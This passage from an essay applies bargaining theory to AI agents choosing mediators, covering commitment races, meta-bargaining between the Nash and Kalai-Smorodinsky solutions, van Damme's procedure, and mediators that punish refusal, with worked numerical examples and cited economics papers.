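All of these frequencies come from the equilibrium in which both agents randomise, and like the 44.3 they are benchmarks. The game also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one agent insists and gets 55 while the other stays flexible and gets 45, without conflict. If Alice and Bob both expected Alice to insist, the race over mediators would move 5 units from Bob to Alice and waste nothing.

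A mediator that favours one side may be less efficient than an unbiased one when the parties have private information. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary*, studies a buyer and a seller who each know privately whether they value a good highly. The intermediary earns a commission on the price, which gives it a reason to propose a high one, and it can neither commit to a proposal nor enforce a deal. If the commission is small enough, bargaining through this intermediary can still produce a higher total gain than letting the seller name the price. The seller never offers a price below his own valuation, but the intermediary does not know that valuation, so it can have reason to try a low price that sometimes secures a sale. An unbiased intermediary does better still. Bob may therefore be right to accept a mediator biased towards Alice, although the bias can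 reduce their total gain.

Selective acceptance can also be defensive. Suppose each agent may insist on exactly 50. If Bob does so, Alice accepts an even split, because that gets her 50 while insisting on 55 gets her 44.3. Both agents insisting on 50 is therefore another equilibrium, with no conflict and an even split. But Bob's condition helps him only if Alice learns of it before she chooses. If they choose simultaneously, insisting on 50 never earns Bob more than staying flexible, and it earns him 0.7 units less if Alice insists on 55.

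People seem to favour this even-handed kind of commitment. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of participants divided €12. One participant proposed a division, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a visible and unbreakable commitment to a minimum share. A purely self-interested responder should have demanded €10, leaving the proposer only the €2 they would get after a rejection, but most commitments were close to an even split. When both participants could commit at once, both again chose roughly half, and in the late rounds they lost almost nothing to failed bargaining, while failures remained common without commitments.

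Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain these choices. AI agents might not share either motive. Still, the experiment shows that bargainers who can commit need not make incompatible commitments, provided both sides regard the same division as the obvious one.

### When agreeing to mediate reveals weakness

The calculations so far assume that a failed attempt at mediation does not change the fallback. But Alice may learn something from Bob's willingness to mediate. If she concludes that he tends to give way, she can refuse the mediator, lock in a demand for 70 and leave him with 30. Plain refusal would then gain her 20 units, rather than losing her 5.7 as in the earlier calculation.

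Keeping the agents' answers confidential is not always a remedy. The mediator could ask each agent privately whether it would accept a compromise, and announce the compromise only if both say yes. Fanning (2019), in *Mediation in reputational bargaining*, attributes this procedure to the veteran mediator John Dunlop and shows that it can fail even when the mediator follows it perfectly.

In Fanning's model, two parties bargain over a dollar with no deadline, and both lose from delay. Each party is either flexible or inflexible, and only that party knows which. An inflexible party always demands the same large share, accepts nothing less and never contacts the mediator, so in effect it has committed both to its demand and to refusing mediation. Without a mediator, flexible parties imitate inflexible ones and hold out, each hoping the other will concede first. A party that reveals it is flexible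 must concede at once if its opponent might still be inflexible.

Suppose the parties now have the confidential mediator, and flexible parties always tell the mediator that they will compromise. If Bob says yes and hears nothing back, he can infer that Alice did not say yes and must be inflexible, so he concedes immediately. But a flexible Alice can foresee this, so she also stays silent to get her full demand instead of the compromise. Fanning proves that even if flexible parties randomize between saying yes and staying silent, the outcomes in every equilibrium are the same as with no mediator.

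The remedy is to make the mediator unreliable, so that it sometimes fails to announce a compromise both parties have accepted. Silence might then result from this failure, so Bob has less reason to conclude that Alice is inflexible and less reason to give in. A flexible Alice therefore gains much less by pretending to be inflexible. Fanning shows that if inflexible parties are rare enough, an equilibrium exists in which all flexible parties contact the mediator and do strictly better than they would without one.

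In one of Fanning's examples, rescaled here so that the parties divide 100 units, inflexible parties demand 75 and each party has a 25% chance of being inflexible. A flexible party expects 25 units without a mediator and 40 with one that announces 79% of accepted compromises. It would expect 44 if everyone knew who was inflexible. When the mediator stays silent, a flexible party's estimate of the chance that its opponent is inflexible rises from 25% to a little over 60%. It would rise to 100% if the mediator announced every accepted compromise. If each party instead has a 50% chance of being inflexible, the mediator can announce only 38% of accepted compromises, and a flexible party expects 30 units.

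In the online appendix to *Mediation in reputational bargaining*, Fanning extends the result to parties that can choose among several demands. Parties might demand more because a mediator is available to soften the consequences. The proof avoids this by making both the compromise and the chance that the mediator announces it depend on the demands, so that neither party gains by changing its demand. The proof applies when each party is very unlikely to be committed.

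Some parties in Fanning's model are inflexible by assumption, so the model cannot show whether an agent would choose to become inflexible. It does show why an uncommitted agent might refuse mediation in order to pass as committed. The numerical example above omits this motive, so it may make plain refusal look too unattractive.

In the model, if parties care only about their expected share, even the best mediator helps only when the inflexible demand, as a fraction of the dollar, is larger than the probability of inflexibility. With demands of 75 units, mediation stops helping once at least three in four parties are inflexible. Fanning finds that someone with the power to impose agreements could do dramatically better, and concludes that the parties' freedom to ignore a mediator limits it far more than the mediator's lack of information does. Alice and Bob's mediator cannot impose an agreement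 on an agent that refuses.

Fanning also cites encouraging evidence from a trial that randomly offered mediation to parties in contested custody cases. Of those offered it, 89% settled out of court, compared with 28% of the control group. The 11% who failed to settle is far below a failure rate of 76.6%. However, a human mediator can also calm the parties and help them agree on the facts, and separating parents probably have more to lose from a failed mediation than Alice's 0.7 units.

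### When commitments may not hold

Other economists have modelled what happens when both parties can try to commit themselves but may fail. These models have no mediator, but they show how much the results depend on the type of commitment available.

*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) models two negotiators who can make binding commitments at a small cost. It repeatedly discards every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other negotiator does. If commitments never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them, one negotiator takes everything, and in the third, conflict is highly likely. If each attempt to commit succeeds only with probability *s*, the only remaining outcome is that both negotiators attempt to commit and conflict occurs with probability *s*².

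A chance that commitments fail removes the two peaceful outcomes. Miettinen and Perea explain that a negotiator does best to stay flexible if the other side's commitment is certain to hold, but that even a small chance of it failing makes it worth attempting a commitment in the hope of being the only one to succeed.

For example, suppose Alice tries to commit to taking all 100 units and succeeds with probability 90%. Both agents get nothing if they fight, and they split the units evenly if neither is committed. If Bob stays flexible, he gets 50 units in the 10% of cases in which Alice fails, so he expects 5. If he makes the same attempt, he has a 9% chance of being the only one to succeed and a 1% chance that both fail, so he expects 9.5 units, minus a small loss from trying. He therefore tries too, and they fight 81% of the time. If Alice were certain to succeed, Bob would do better not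 to try, because he would get nothing either way and would avoid that loss.

Alice's commitment fails to deter Bob because it leaves him with nothing to lose. The same happens with mediators if Alice insists on the full 55.7 units. A clash is then no worse for Bob than accepting her mediator, so any chance that she will relent makes it worthwhile for him to insist too. If she asks for somewhat less, he has a reason to avoid the clash. According to Miettinen's *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (2022), the key finding of this literature is that costly commitments with uncertain success can make inefficiency unavoidable.

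That finding depends on where the uncertainty comes from. In the 2008 model, a commitment is as likely to hold after a modest demand as after an extreme one. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) instead lets the parties decide whether to back down after they learn the penalty for doing so. If the penalty is either zero or larger than the whole resource, disagreement is always possible. If intermediate penalties are also possible and the parties observe them with slight errors, disagreement often disappears. It never occurs when both parties face the same penalty, or when their penalties are independent and high ones are likely enough.

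The difference comes from how a party's demand affects its opponent. The more Alice demands, the less Bob gets by conceding, and the more likely he is to stick to his own demand. Alice can ignore this effect in the 2008 model but not in Dutta's. Commitments about mediators probably resemble those in Dutta's model whenever an agent can reconsider but loses something by doing so. A condition that leaves Bob with 48 units gives him a stronger reason to back down than one that leaves him with 45. A commitment built irreversibly into an agent's code is closer to the zero-or-prohibitive case, in which disagreement remains possible.

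The outcome also depends on how long commitments last. In Miettinen and Perea's model, commitments expire after each round and everyone knows who will make the next offer. The parties then agree immediately, because the proposer doesn't need to commit and can respond to what the other has done. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) studies commitments that lapse at random. Negotiators start with incompatible commitments and wait until one lapses, and the terms are more equal if commitments lapse quickly. If Alice's and Bob's conditions also lapsed at random, a clash would delay mediation without ruling it out, and the harm would depend on how much the agents lost by waiting.

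More parties can make the problem worse. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, study three or more players who can each declare a minimum share they require in return for their vote. Such a declaration has the same form as selective acceptance, and it becomes binding with some fixed probability. If every player must consent, there is always an equilibrium in which all of them make extremely aggressive declarations and agreement is delayed. If declarations are unlikely enough to bind, every equilibrium of the kind they study involves delay, and this holds for a wider range of probabilities when there are more players.

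Delay disappears if the rules require only the consent of all but one player. A proposer then leaves out whoever asks for the most, so the players compete to ask for less. Alice and Bob cannot use this remedy, because a mediator needs both of them to settle their dispute. It might work for a larger group if the mediator could reach a useful settlement without the most demanding agent.

### Commitments that rule out actions

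Refusing a mediator rules out one way of settling the dispute without fixing the agent's demand. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) analyses commitments of this type. Two players first simultaneously and irrevocably limit themselves to a range of numbers between 0 and 1, which could represent tax rates or levels of output. Each player then sees the other's range and picks a number from its own. The model assumes that, for any choice by the opponent, a player's payoff has a single peak and falls on either side.

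The players can reach any Nash equilibrium of the original game by each limiting itself to its equilibrium choice. Even though they commit at the same time, they can also reach the outcome that would occur if one of them moved first, with the leader limiting itself to a single number and the follower keeping every option open. Alice gets 55 units in much the same way when she insists and Bob stays flexible. Being able to rule out actions doesn't determine which of these outcomes will occur, so it doesn't by itself favour the agent that refuses.

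In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade and colleagues also let players narrow their ranges over several rounds, and find that this adds no new outcomes. Their players learn nothing about the world between rounds, so the result does not contradict the case for DiGiovanni's partial commitments. If Alice gains by committing in stages, the gain probably comes from what she learns between stages.

The outcomes that players can reach by ruling out actions are almost always inefficient, meaning that some other pair of choices would be better for both. This result doesn't apply directly to Alice and Bob, because they are dividing a fixed resource and a split of 55 and 45 wastes nothing. The theorems also don't cover games in which players randomise between a few options, as Alice and Bob do.

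Ruling out actions can help both players in some games. Bade and colleagues suggest that two countries competing for business could use such limits to moderate a race to cut taxes. Alice and Bob might similarly try to rule out mediators that favour themselves. But if only Alice does this, Bob can still insist on 55 and leave her with 45. If Bob does it first, Alice gains by keeping the option of a mediator that favours her.

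## Bargaining over the mediator's rule, and whether the regress ends

An agent can also commit to a rule instead of a share. Alice might accept only mediators that use a certain bargaining solution, and say she is only asking for neutrality. Bob will find this harder to dismiss than a bare demand for 55 units. But several rules have a good claim to be neutral, and they don't always lead to the same agreement. If the agents disagree about how to choose between rules, they may need a further procedure to settle that, and so on with no obvious end.

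### Two neutral rules that disagree

Alice and Bob have been symmetric up to now, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions have both given each of them 50 units. Suppose instead that the resource is computing capacity, and that Alice can use all 100 units but Bob can use at most 50. An agent's payoff is the number of units it receives and can use, so the two payoffs sum to at most 100 and Bob's is at most 50. For simplicity, suppose also that both get nothing if they fail to agree.

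Let *a* and *b* be Alice's and Bob's payoffs, and let *a*₀ and *b*₀ be what they get without an agreement. Let *A* and *B* be the most that each could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than having none. The two solutions are:

- Nash: choose the agreement that maximises (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *b*₀).
- Kalai-Smorodinsky: choose the best agreement for which (*a* − *a*₀)/(*A* − *a*₀) = (*b* − *b*₀)/(*B* − *b*₀).

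Here *a*₀ and *b*₀ are both zero, so the Nash solution maximises *ab*. If the agents waste nothing, *a* = 100 − *b*, and the product is 100*b* − *b*². This rises until *b* reaches 50, which is Bob's limit, so each agent gets 50.

For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, *A* is 100 and *B* is 50. The condition becomes *a*/100 = *b*/50, so Alice must get twice as much as Bob. She gets 66.7 units and he gets 33.3, which is two-thirds of the most each could get. Alice gains 16.7 units if the mediator uses this rule instead of Nash's, and Bob loses the same amount.

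Both agents can defend their preferred rule without mentioning what they gain from it. Bob can point out that if he could use all 100 units, both rules would give an even split. His limit only removes agreements that give him more than 50, which neither rule would have chosen, so he can argue that it shouldn't reduce his share. The principle that removing unchosen options shouldn't change the outcome is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Alice can reply that an even split gives Bob everything he can use but gives her only half of what she can use, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them the same fraction of what they can use.

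Adding more axioms does not settle the matter. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, calls a solution standard if it never chooses an agreement when another would be better for everyone, treats identically placed parties identically, and does not depend on the scale used to measure each party's payoff. The Nash solution is the only standard solution that satisfies independence. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies monotonicity, which roughly means that a party never loses because the available agreements have improved for it. No standard solution has both properties, so the agents have to decide which one matters more.

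The parties could also choose from many other rules. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes a family of rules with the Nash solution at one extreme. Each works like an arbitrator who asks several inequality-averse experts to score every agreement, then picks the agreement with the highest score from any of them. *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* (2015) covers rules that give the parties different weights. If Alice represented three companies and Bob represented two, she might propose maximising *a*^0.6 × *b*^0.4, which would give her 60 units and him 40.

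The parties could narrow the dispute by requiring the rule to satisfy what Rachmilevitch calls Kalai-Smorodinsky-Nash robustness. Each party must then get at least the smaller of its payoffs under the Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash solutions. This guarantees Alice 50 units and Bob 33.3, which leaves 16.7 in dispute.

Agents may choose their idea of fairness to gain an advantage. A participant in the forum discussion *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness* considers a population of bargainers who share one idea of a fair deal. If a single exploitable agent accepts a skewed version, and that version does no worse against everyone else, each bargainer has a reason to adopt it. But when two agents with versions skewed in opposite directions meet, they destroy a great deal of value. The war Kokotajlo imagines between sincere users of the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions could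 therefore also start between agents who adopted their solutions for advantage.

### Van Damme's game

Economists call bargaining over which solution to use meta-bargaining. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit the first model of it to van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*. In that model, two players each propose a bargaining solution, and a fixed procedure settles any clash:

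1. Apply each player's solution to the available agreements to find what that player demands for itself.
2. Discard every agreement that would give either player more than it has just demanded.
3. Apply the same two solutions to the agreements that remain, and repeat.

Suppose Alice proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Bob proposes the Nash solution. Alice demands 66.7 units and Bob demands 50, which is 16.7 more than they have. The procedure discards every agreement that gives Alice more than 66.7, so the most she can hope for falls from 100 to 66.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky condition is now *a*/66.7 = *b*/50, and her demand falls to 57.1. The next rounds work in the same way:

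| Round | Most Alice can get | Most Bob can get | Alice's demand | Bob's demand | Excess over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 66.7 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 50 | 57.1 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 57.1 | 50 | 53.3 | 50 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 53.3 | 50 | 51.6 | 50 | 1.6 |

In round *t*, Alice demands 50/(1 − 1/2^(*t*+1)) units. The excess roughly halves each time, and her demand approaches 50.

Only Alice's demand moves, because the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on the most she could get, and each round lowers that to her last demand. The Nash solution stays at the even split, where the product of the payoffs is largest, because the procedure never discards that point.

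Now let both agents choose between the two solutions. Alice's payoff comes first:

| | Bob proposes Nash | Bob proposes Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice proposes Nash** | 50, 50 | 50, 33.3 |
| **Alice proposes Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 50, 50 | 66.7, 33.3 |

Bob does better by proposing the Nash solution, whatever Alice proposes. If they both proposed the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, he could gain 16.7 units by switching, so that pair of proposals is not an equilibrium. If Bob proposes the Nash solution, Alice gets 50 from either proposal, so she might as well propose the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution unless the extra rounds would leave her worse off.

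The theorem in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* covers a much larger set of choices. Players may propose any solution that satisfies four axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** no other available agreement is better for one player and at least as good for the other.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the units in which a player's payoff is measured does not change the agreement.
- **Symmetry:** players in identical positions get identical payoffs.
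- **Risk sensitivity:** a player does not lose when its opponent becomes more averse to risk.

Among these solutions, only Nash's is an equilibrium in every two-player bargaining problem. If both players propose it, neither can gain by proposing another solution that satisfies the axioms. Alice's rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, satisfies all four axioms, so the theorem does not exclude it by assumption.

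Van Damme also proves that in any given problem the outcomes chosen by the permitted solutions form a connected set, with no gaps. In Alice and Bob's problem, one permitted solution gives Alice 50 units and another gives her 66.7, so every division in between is also chosen by some permitted solution. The four axioms therefore leave the agents free to argue for any of those divisions, and the procedure selects one.

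This procedure also removes the advantage of going first, at least between these two rules. Suppose Alice announces, before Bob has chosen, that she will propose only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Bob replies with the Nash solution, and they still end at 50 each. Her commitment gives him no reason to yield because the procedure keeps reducing her demand after she commits.

A commitment to a fixed share would behave differently. If Alice's "solution" gave her 60 units whenever 60 were available, she would demand 60 in every round while Bob demanded 50, and their demands would never converge. Van Damme's axioms exclude this rule because it would give Alice 60 even if she and Bob were in identical positions. But the argument about mediators is about this kind of selective acceptance, and nothing so far explains why Alice would agree to give it up.

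Trockel's *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (2002) removes this restriction. Players in Trockel's game may propose any bargaining solution, and the game works for any number of players and still supports the Nash solution. This makes the result much more useful against stubborn proposals, but Alice can still commit to staying out of the game.

### Other procedures, other winners

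One cell of the last table shows a defect in van Damme's procedure. If Alice proposes the Nash solution and Bob proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each proposes the rule that favours the other. Alice demands 50 units and Bob demands 33.3. The procedure then discards every agreement that would give either of them more, so 16.7 units go unused. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, identifies this failure of Pareto optimality and gives a modified procedure under which van Damme's conclusions about the Nash solution still hold.

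A more serious difficulty for Bob is that a different procedure favours Alice. The economist Youngsub Chun altered van Damme's procedure so that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution passes the same equilibrium test. Chun's version is not Pareto optimal either. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) repairs it, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is still the only one to pass. Neither Alice nor Bob can therefore dismiss the other's procedure as badly designed, provided Alice uses the repaired version of Chun's.

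Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, modifies both procedures to remove undesirable properties, then describes a further variant of Chun's that supports only a third solution, the Egalitarian, which gives the parties equal gains. Alice and Bob would get 50 units each if they measured their gains in units, but Alice would get 66.7 and Bob 33.3 if they measured them as a share of what each could use. So agents who had agreed on this procedure could still fight over how to measure gains.

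Some procedures produce a compromise between the rules. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) describes one that repeatedly raises the disagreement point until it reaches an efficient agreement. A simple version guarantees each agent the smaller of its payoffs under the two proposed rules. Alice is then sure of 50 units and Bob of 33.3. The remaining 16.7 could go to either of them, so both rules divide it evenly, and the agents end with 58.3 and 41.7.

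This compromise rewards exaggeration. If Alice could propose a rule that gave her 80 units and Bob 20, the guarantees would be 50 and 20, with 30 units left to divide. She would end with 65 even if she accepted the Nash solution for the rest. Under van Damme's procedure, her more ambitious rule gained her nothing.

Small details of a negotiation can also determine which bargaining rule the outcome follows. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014), players make claims and may then either revise them to reach a compromise or press them in a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the players cannot revise their claims, the outcome is the Nash solution. If they can revise them freely, it is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Whether the mediator accepts amended claims could therefore make a difference of 16.7 units to Alice and Bob.

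People in experiments respond to procedures in much the same way. Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2005), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, studied problems like bankruptcy, in which valid claims exceed the money available. They compared three rules. If Alice claimed 100 units and Bob claimed 50, with 100 to divide, the rules would give:

| Rule | How it works | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
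| Constrained equal awards | Equal payments, but nobody gets more than they claimed | 50 | 50 |
| Proportional | The same fraction of each claim | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Constrained equal losses | Equal shortfalls, but nobody gets less than zero | 75 | 25 |

The first two divisions match the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky outcomes in the example. Participants played three games, each designed to have one of the three rules as its only equilibrium, and Herrero and colleagues report that play easily converged on that game's rule. In a fourth game, which rewarded players for agreeing on a rule but did not favour any of the three, the proportional rule overwhelmingly prevailed.

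The fourth game is encouraging because people facing three respectable rules mostly settled on the same one without a procedure pushing them towards it. But its players could not do well by insisting on their own favourite, because only matching choices were stable. AI agents might also find a different rule obvious. If they shared the human preference for proportional division, it would favour Alice here, and Bob would have a reason to commit before that norm was established.

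### Rules that would choose themselves

Perhaps the agents could stop arguing about procedures if one rule, when used to choose between rules, selected itself. The Nash solution does this in the example. Suppose the agents get nothing unless they agree on one of the two solutions or a lottery between them. The product of their payoffs is 2,500 for the even split and about 2,222 for payoffs of 66.7 and 33.3, and every lottery falls in between. The Nash solution maximizes this product, so it selects the even split, which is its own outcome.

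The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fails the test because it does not choose itself. The most that Alice can now get is 66.7 units and the most that Bob can get is 50, so it chooses a lottery worth 57.1 to her and 42.9 to him. Bob could cite this in favor of his rule. Alice could answer that the test is biased, because any rule that ignores irrelevant alternatives will keep its original choice when other options disappear. The result also depends on what happens if the agents can't agree. If each were guaranteed the smaller of its two payoffs, as in the compromise procedure above, both rules would choose 58.3 for Alice and 41.7 for Bob, and neither would choose itself.

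A rule can also choose itself and still be unfair. If Alice decides which rule to use, she will always choose "Alice decides", and Bob would likewise choose "Bob decides". Semih Koray's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (2000) shows that, in voting over at least three options, dictatorship is the only rule that always chooses itself, treats all options alike and respects unanimous preferences. This result does not apply to the Nash solution, because the Nash solution uses the sizes of the payoffs and the disagreement point, while Koray's voters only rank their options.

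Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied a related property in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004). They call a voting rule self-stable if voters using it would not replace it with another, and they show that some groups have no such rule. With only two agents, a rule that both must consent to any change is easily self-stable. If Alice and Bob already had a mediator, Bob would veto a switch from the Nash solution to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and Alice would veto the reverse.

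Self-stability can therefore preserve a mediator after the agents have adopted it, but they still need some prior agreement about how to choose the first one. Self-stability may even make that choice more contentious, since whoever gets their preferred rule adopted can keep it.

### Where the regress can stop

Moving up a level does not make the dispute smaller. Alice and Bob first disagreed over two rules 16.7 units apart. If they instead argue over whether to use van Damme's procedure or Chun's, and each procedure leads to the rule it supports, the difference is still 16.7 units. The excess shrinks from round to round inside van Damme's procedure, but only after both agents have accepted it.

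Meta-bargaining theory therefore shows that a regress of races can end at a definite rule if two conditions hold. Both agents must already accept the procedure for settling clashes, and neither may make a binding commitment before that procedure starts. The first condition might hold if a court or a common developer imposed a procedure, or if one was so widely used that neither agent thought to question it. The second is harder to meet, because agents like those in DiGiovanni's model can bind themselves before bargaining begins. Van Damme's players have no earlier period in which to do this.

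Agents can also influence the outcome in advance without committing to anything about mediators. If they expect the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Bob has a reason to buy hardware that would let him use all 100 units. This would raise his share from 33.3 to 50, so he would pay up to 16.7 units for it, even though his existing hardware can already use 50 units. If they expect the Nash solution, Alice has a reason to find an alternative to agreement, since one worth 20 units would raise her share from 50 to 60.

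In *Benevolent Mediation in the Shadow of Conflict* (Esteban 2018), players can make this kind of wasteful investment to manipulate an arbitrator. The paper proposes a procedure that minimizes these investments, even when the players know everything about the dispute and the arbitrator knows nothing. A designer can therefore limit what agents gain from their preparations, but only if the agents expect to use that procedure when they decide how to prepare.

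Alice also doesn't need to win a separate, earlier race at every level. She can commit to rejecting any agreement that gives her less than 55 units, whichever rule, procedure or higher procedure produces it. Bob can do the same. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by adding another layer of neutral procedure, because the same commitments would cover that layer too. The agents are back in the race over minimum shares, where how much each can get depends on the other's fallback.

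The fallback also affects how much the choice between respectable rules matters. Suppose each agent could still get 44.3 units by bargaining directly, although Bob's limit would probably change that figure. The Nash solution still gives 50 each. Alice could gain at most 11.4 units over her fallback and Bob at most 5.7, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her twice his gain, for totals of 51.9 and 48.1. Each agent's share now differs by 1.9 units between the two rules, down from 16.7.

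The two rules differ so little in what they give each agent that insisting on one is a poor gamble. Suppose each agent either insists on its preferred rule or stays flexible. If only one insists, the mediator uses that agent's rule. If neither does, it tosses a fair coin between the two, and if both do, they bargain directly. Compared with staying flexible, insisting gains either agent about 0.95 units when the other is flexible, but when the other insists too, it loses Alice 5.7 units and Bob 3.8. In the equilibrium where both randomise, Alice insists one time in five and Bob one time in seven, so both insist and lose the mediator in only 1 case in 35.

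By contrast, when the agents could each insist on 55 units, mediation failed in 76.6% of cases. A designer would therefore gain a lot by getting agents to argue only about which established rule to use. But an agent that can also insist on a share without tying it to a rule has no reason to argue only over the 1.9 units that separate these two rules.

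## Mediators that respond to refusal

So far, refusing a mediator has only sent Alice and Bob back to direct bargaining. But if Alice joins and Bob doesn't, a mediator that acts for its members still controls Alice's side of the dispute. It can announce in advance that it will use that control against Bob if he stays out. If staying out then looks bad enough, he will join.

Monderer and Tennenholtz's definition of a mediator allows for this, because their mediator has a separate plan for every group of agents that might join. Alice and Bob's mediator would have one plan for both of them, one for Alice alone and one for Bob alone. The plans for one agent alone can make it a mediated equilibrium for both to join.

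### Punishing refusal in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds a mediator that cooperates for both players if both join, and defects on behalf of a player who joins alone. Alice's payoff comes first:

| | Bob defects | Bob cooperates | Bob joins |
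|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice defects** | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice cooperates** | −5, 7 | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
| **Alice joins** | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 2, 2 |

Joining never gives Alice less than defecting, and it gives her 2 more if Bob joins too. Bob can't gain by committing first, either. If he visibly binds himself to stay out and defect, the mediator defects for Alice and he gets 0 instead of 2. Alice loses nothing by punishing him this way, because defecting is already her best reply to a defector.

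In the paper's experiments, agents trained by trial and error almost never cooperated without the mediator. When the mediator was available, each agent joined it at least 96% of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate about 98% of the time when both had joined.

Adding a third agent creates a new difficulty. Suppose each agent can contribute one unit to a common pot, which is doubled and then divided equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each gains 1. A mediator that maximises its members' total payoff will contribute on behalf of any two agents that join, even if the third stays out. The two members then gain 1/3 each, while the third agent gains 4/3. This mediator therefore gives the agents a reason to race to be the first to visibly refuse.

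A mediator can remove that reason to stay out by contributing for a pair only 75% of the time. The outsider then expects to gain 1, the same as if it joined. But the two members now expect 1/4 each instead of 1/3, so the mediator has to stick to a plan they would prefer it to drop. In a version with ten agents, training with the simple mediator achieved almost none of the possible gain, while training with one that also discouraged staying out achieved about 83% of it.

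### The same approach with 100 units

Now suppose that Alice and Bob's mediator splits the resource evenly if both join, and holds out for 50 on behalf of an agent that joins alone. An agent that stays out can hold back or lock in 70, as before:

| | Bob joins | Bob holds back | Bob locks in 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice joins** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | −20, −20 |
| **Alice holds back** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
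| **Alice locks in 70** | −20, −20 | 70, 30 | −20, −20 |

If Bob joins, Alice can do no better than join too, since locking in 70 would now start a fight. But if Bob stays out, she does better by staying out too. She can then get 70 if he holds back, and 30 instead of −20 if he has locked in his demand. If he randomises as in the original race, she gets 30 by joining and the usual 44.3 by staying out.

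The agreement to join is also fragile. Holding back independently gives Alice as much as joining does in the first two columns, and 50 units more in the third. If she sees any chance that Bob will lock in 70, she should hold back. If Bob expects her to hold back, he should lock in 70.

A tougher mediator could lock in a demand for 70 on behalf of an agent that joins alone. Holding back when the other agent joins would then yield only 30, so joining would be strictly the best reply to joining. If Alice thinks Bob will either join or lock in a demand for 70, she should join as long as she puts the chance that he locks in the demand below 2/7.

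This toughness has two drawbacks. First, if a security rule prevents Bob from delegating and he innocently holds back, he gets 30 units instead of 50. Second, punishing refusal strengthens a biased mediator as much as a fair one, so choosing the mediator becomes more valuable. Suppose Alice irrevocably joins a mediator that gives her 60 units if Bob joins and locks in 70 for her if he doesn't. Bob's fallback falls from 44.3 to 30, so he accepts 40. By going first, Alice could get at most 55.7 units without this threat, but up to 70 with it.

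### Agents that have already refused

None of these plans helps Alice if Bob has already committed to refusing the mediator and demanding 70. If she joins, the mediator fights on her behalf and she gets −20, whereas she gets 30 by giving way. So she stays out, and Bob gets his 70. The mediator can deter Bob only if he learns its plan while he is still free to choose and expects Alice to join.

Bob's refusal is easier to overcome if he has bound himself to stay out but hasn't yet settled his demand. Alice can visibly join the mediator that holds out for 50, and Bob's best reply is then to settle for the other 50. She must join before he commits to demanding 70, so both agents have a reason to hurry. But rushing to join the same even-handed mediator is much safer than rushing to make demands, because agents that join simultaneously get 50 each.

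The threat works only if Alice cannot withdraw from the mediator and the mediator cannot change its plan. If Alice could withdraw, Bob could lock in 70 and expect her to leave and give way. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* argues that in two-player games an outsider can never benefit from a mediator that simply does its best for a lone member. This is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma but not of Chicken, where the mediator does best for Alice by accepting Bob's locked-in demand, which gives him more than he would have got by joining.

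A court or developer with power over both agents could discourage early refusals with a fine. Successfully locking in 70 gains Bob 20 units over the even split, so any fine above 20 units would deter him if he expected to pay it. A mediator cannot collect this fine from an agent that never joined unless someone else gives it that power.

In larger groups, a mediator has more control over a lone refuser but may still be powerless against several. Peleg and Procaccia (2020), in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, give an example in which five voters choose an option and the one with the most votes wins. If one voter refuses to join, the mediator can use the other four votes to elect that voter's least favourite option. If three voters refuse together and agree on an option, the mediator cannot stop them with the remaining two votes. Alice and Bob's mediator is also weak after a refusal, because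 it controls only one of the two parties.

Peleg and Procaccia also consider mediators that tailor the punishment to what the outsiders do. This would not help Alice's mediator deter Bob, because a fixed demand for 50 already gives him 50 if he holds back and −20 if he locks in 70. Fighting would also be no less damaging if the mediator could see his locked-in demand.

### Programs that do the punishing

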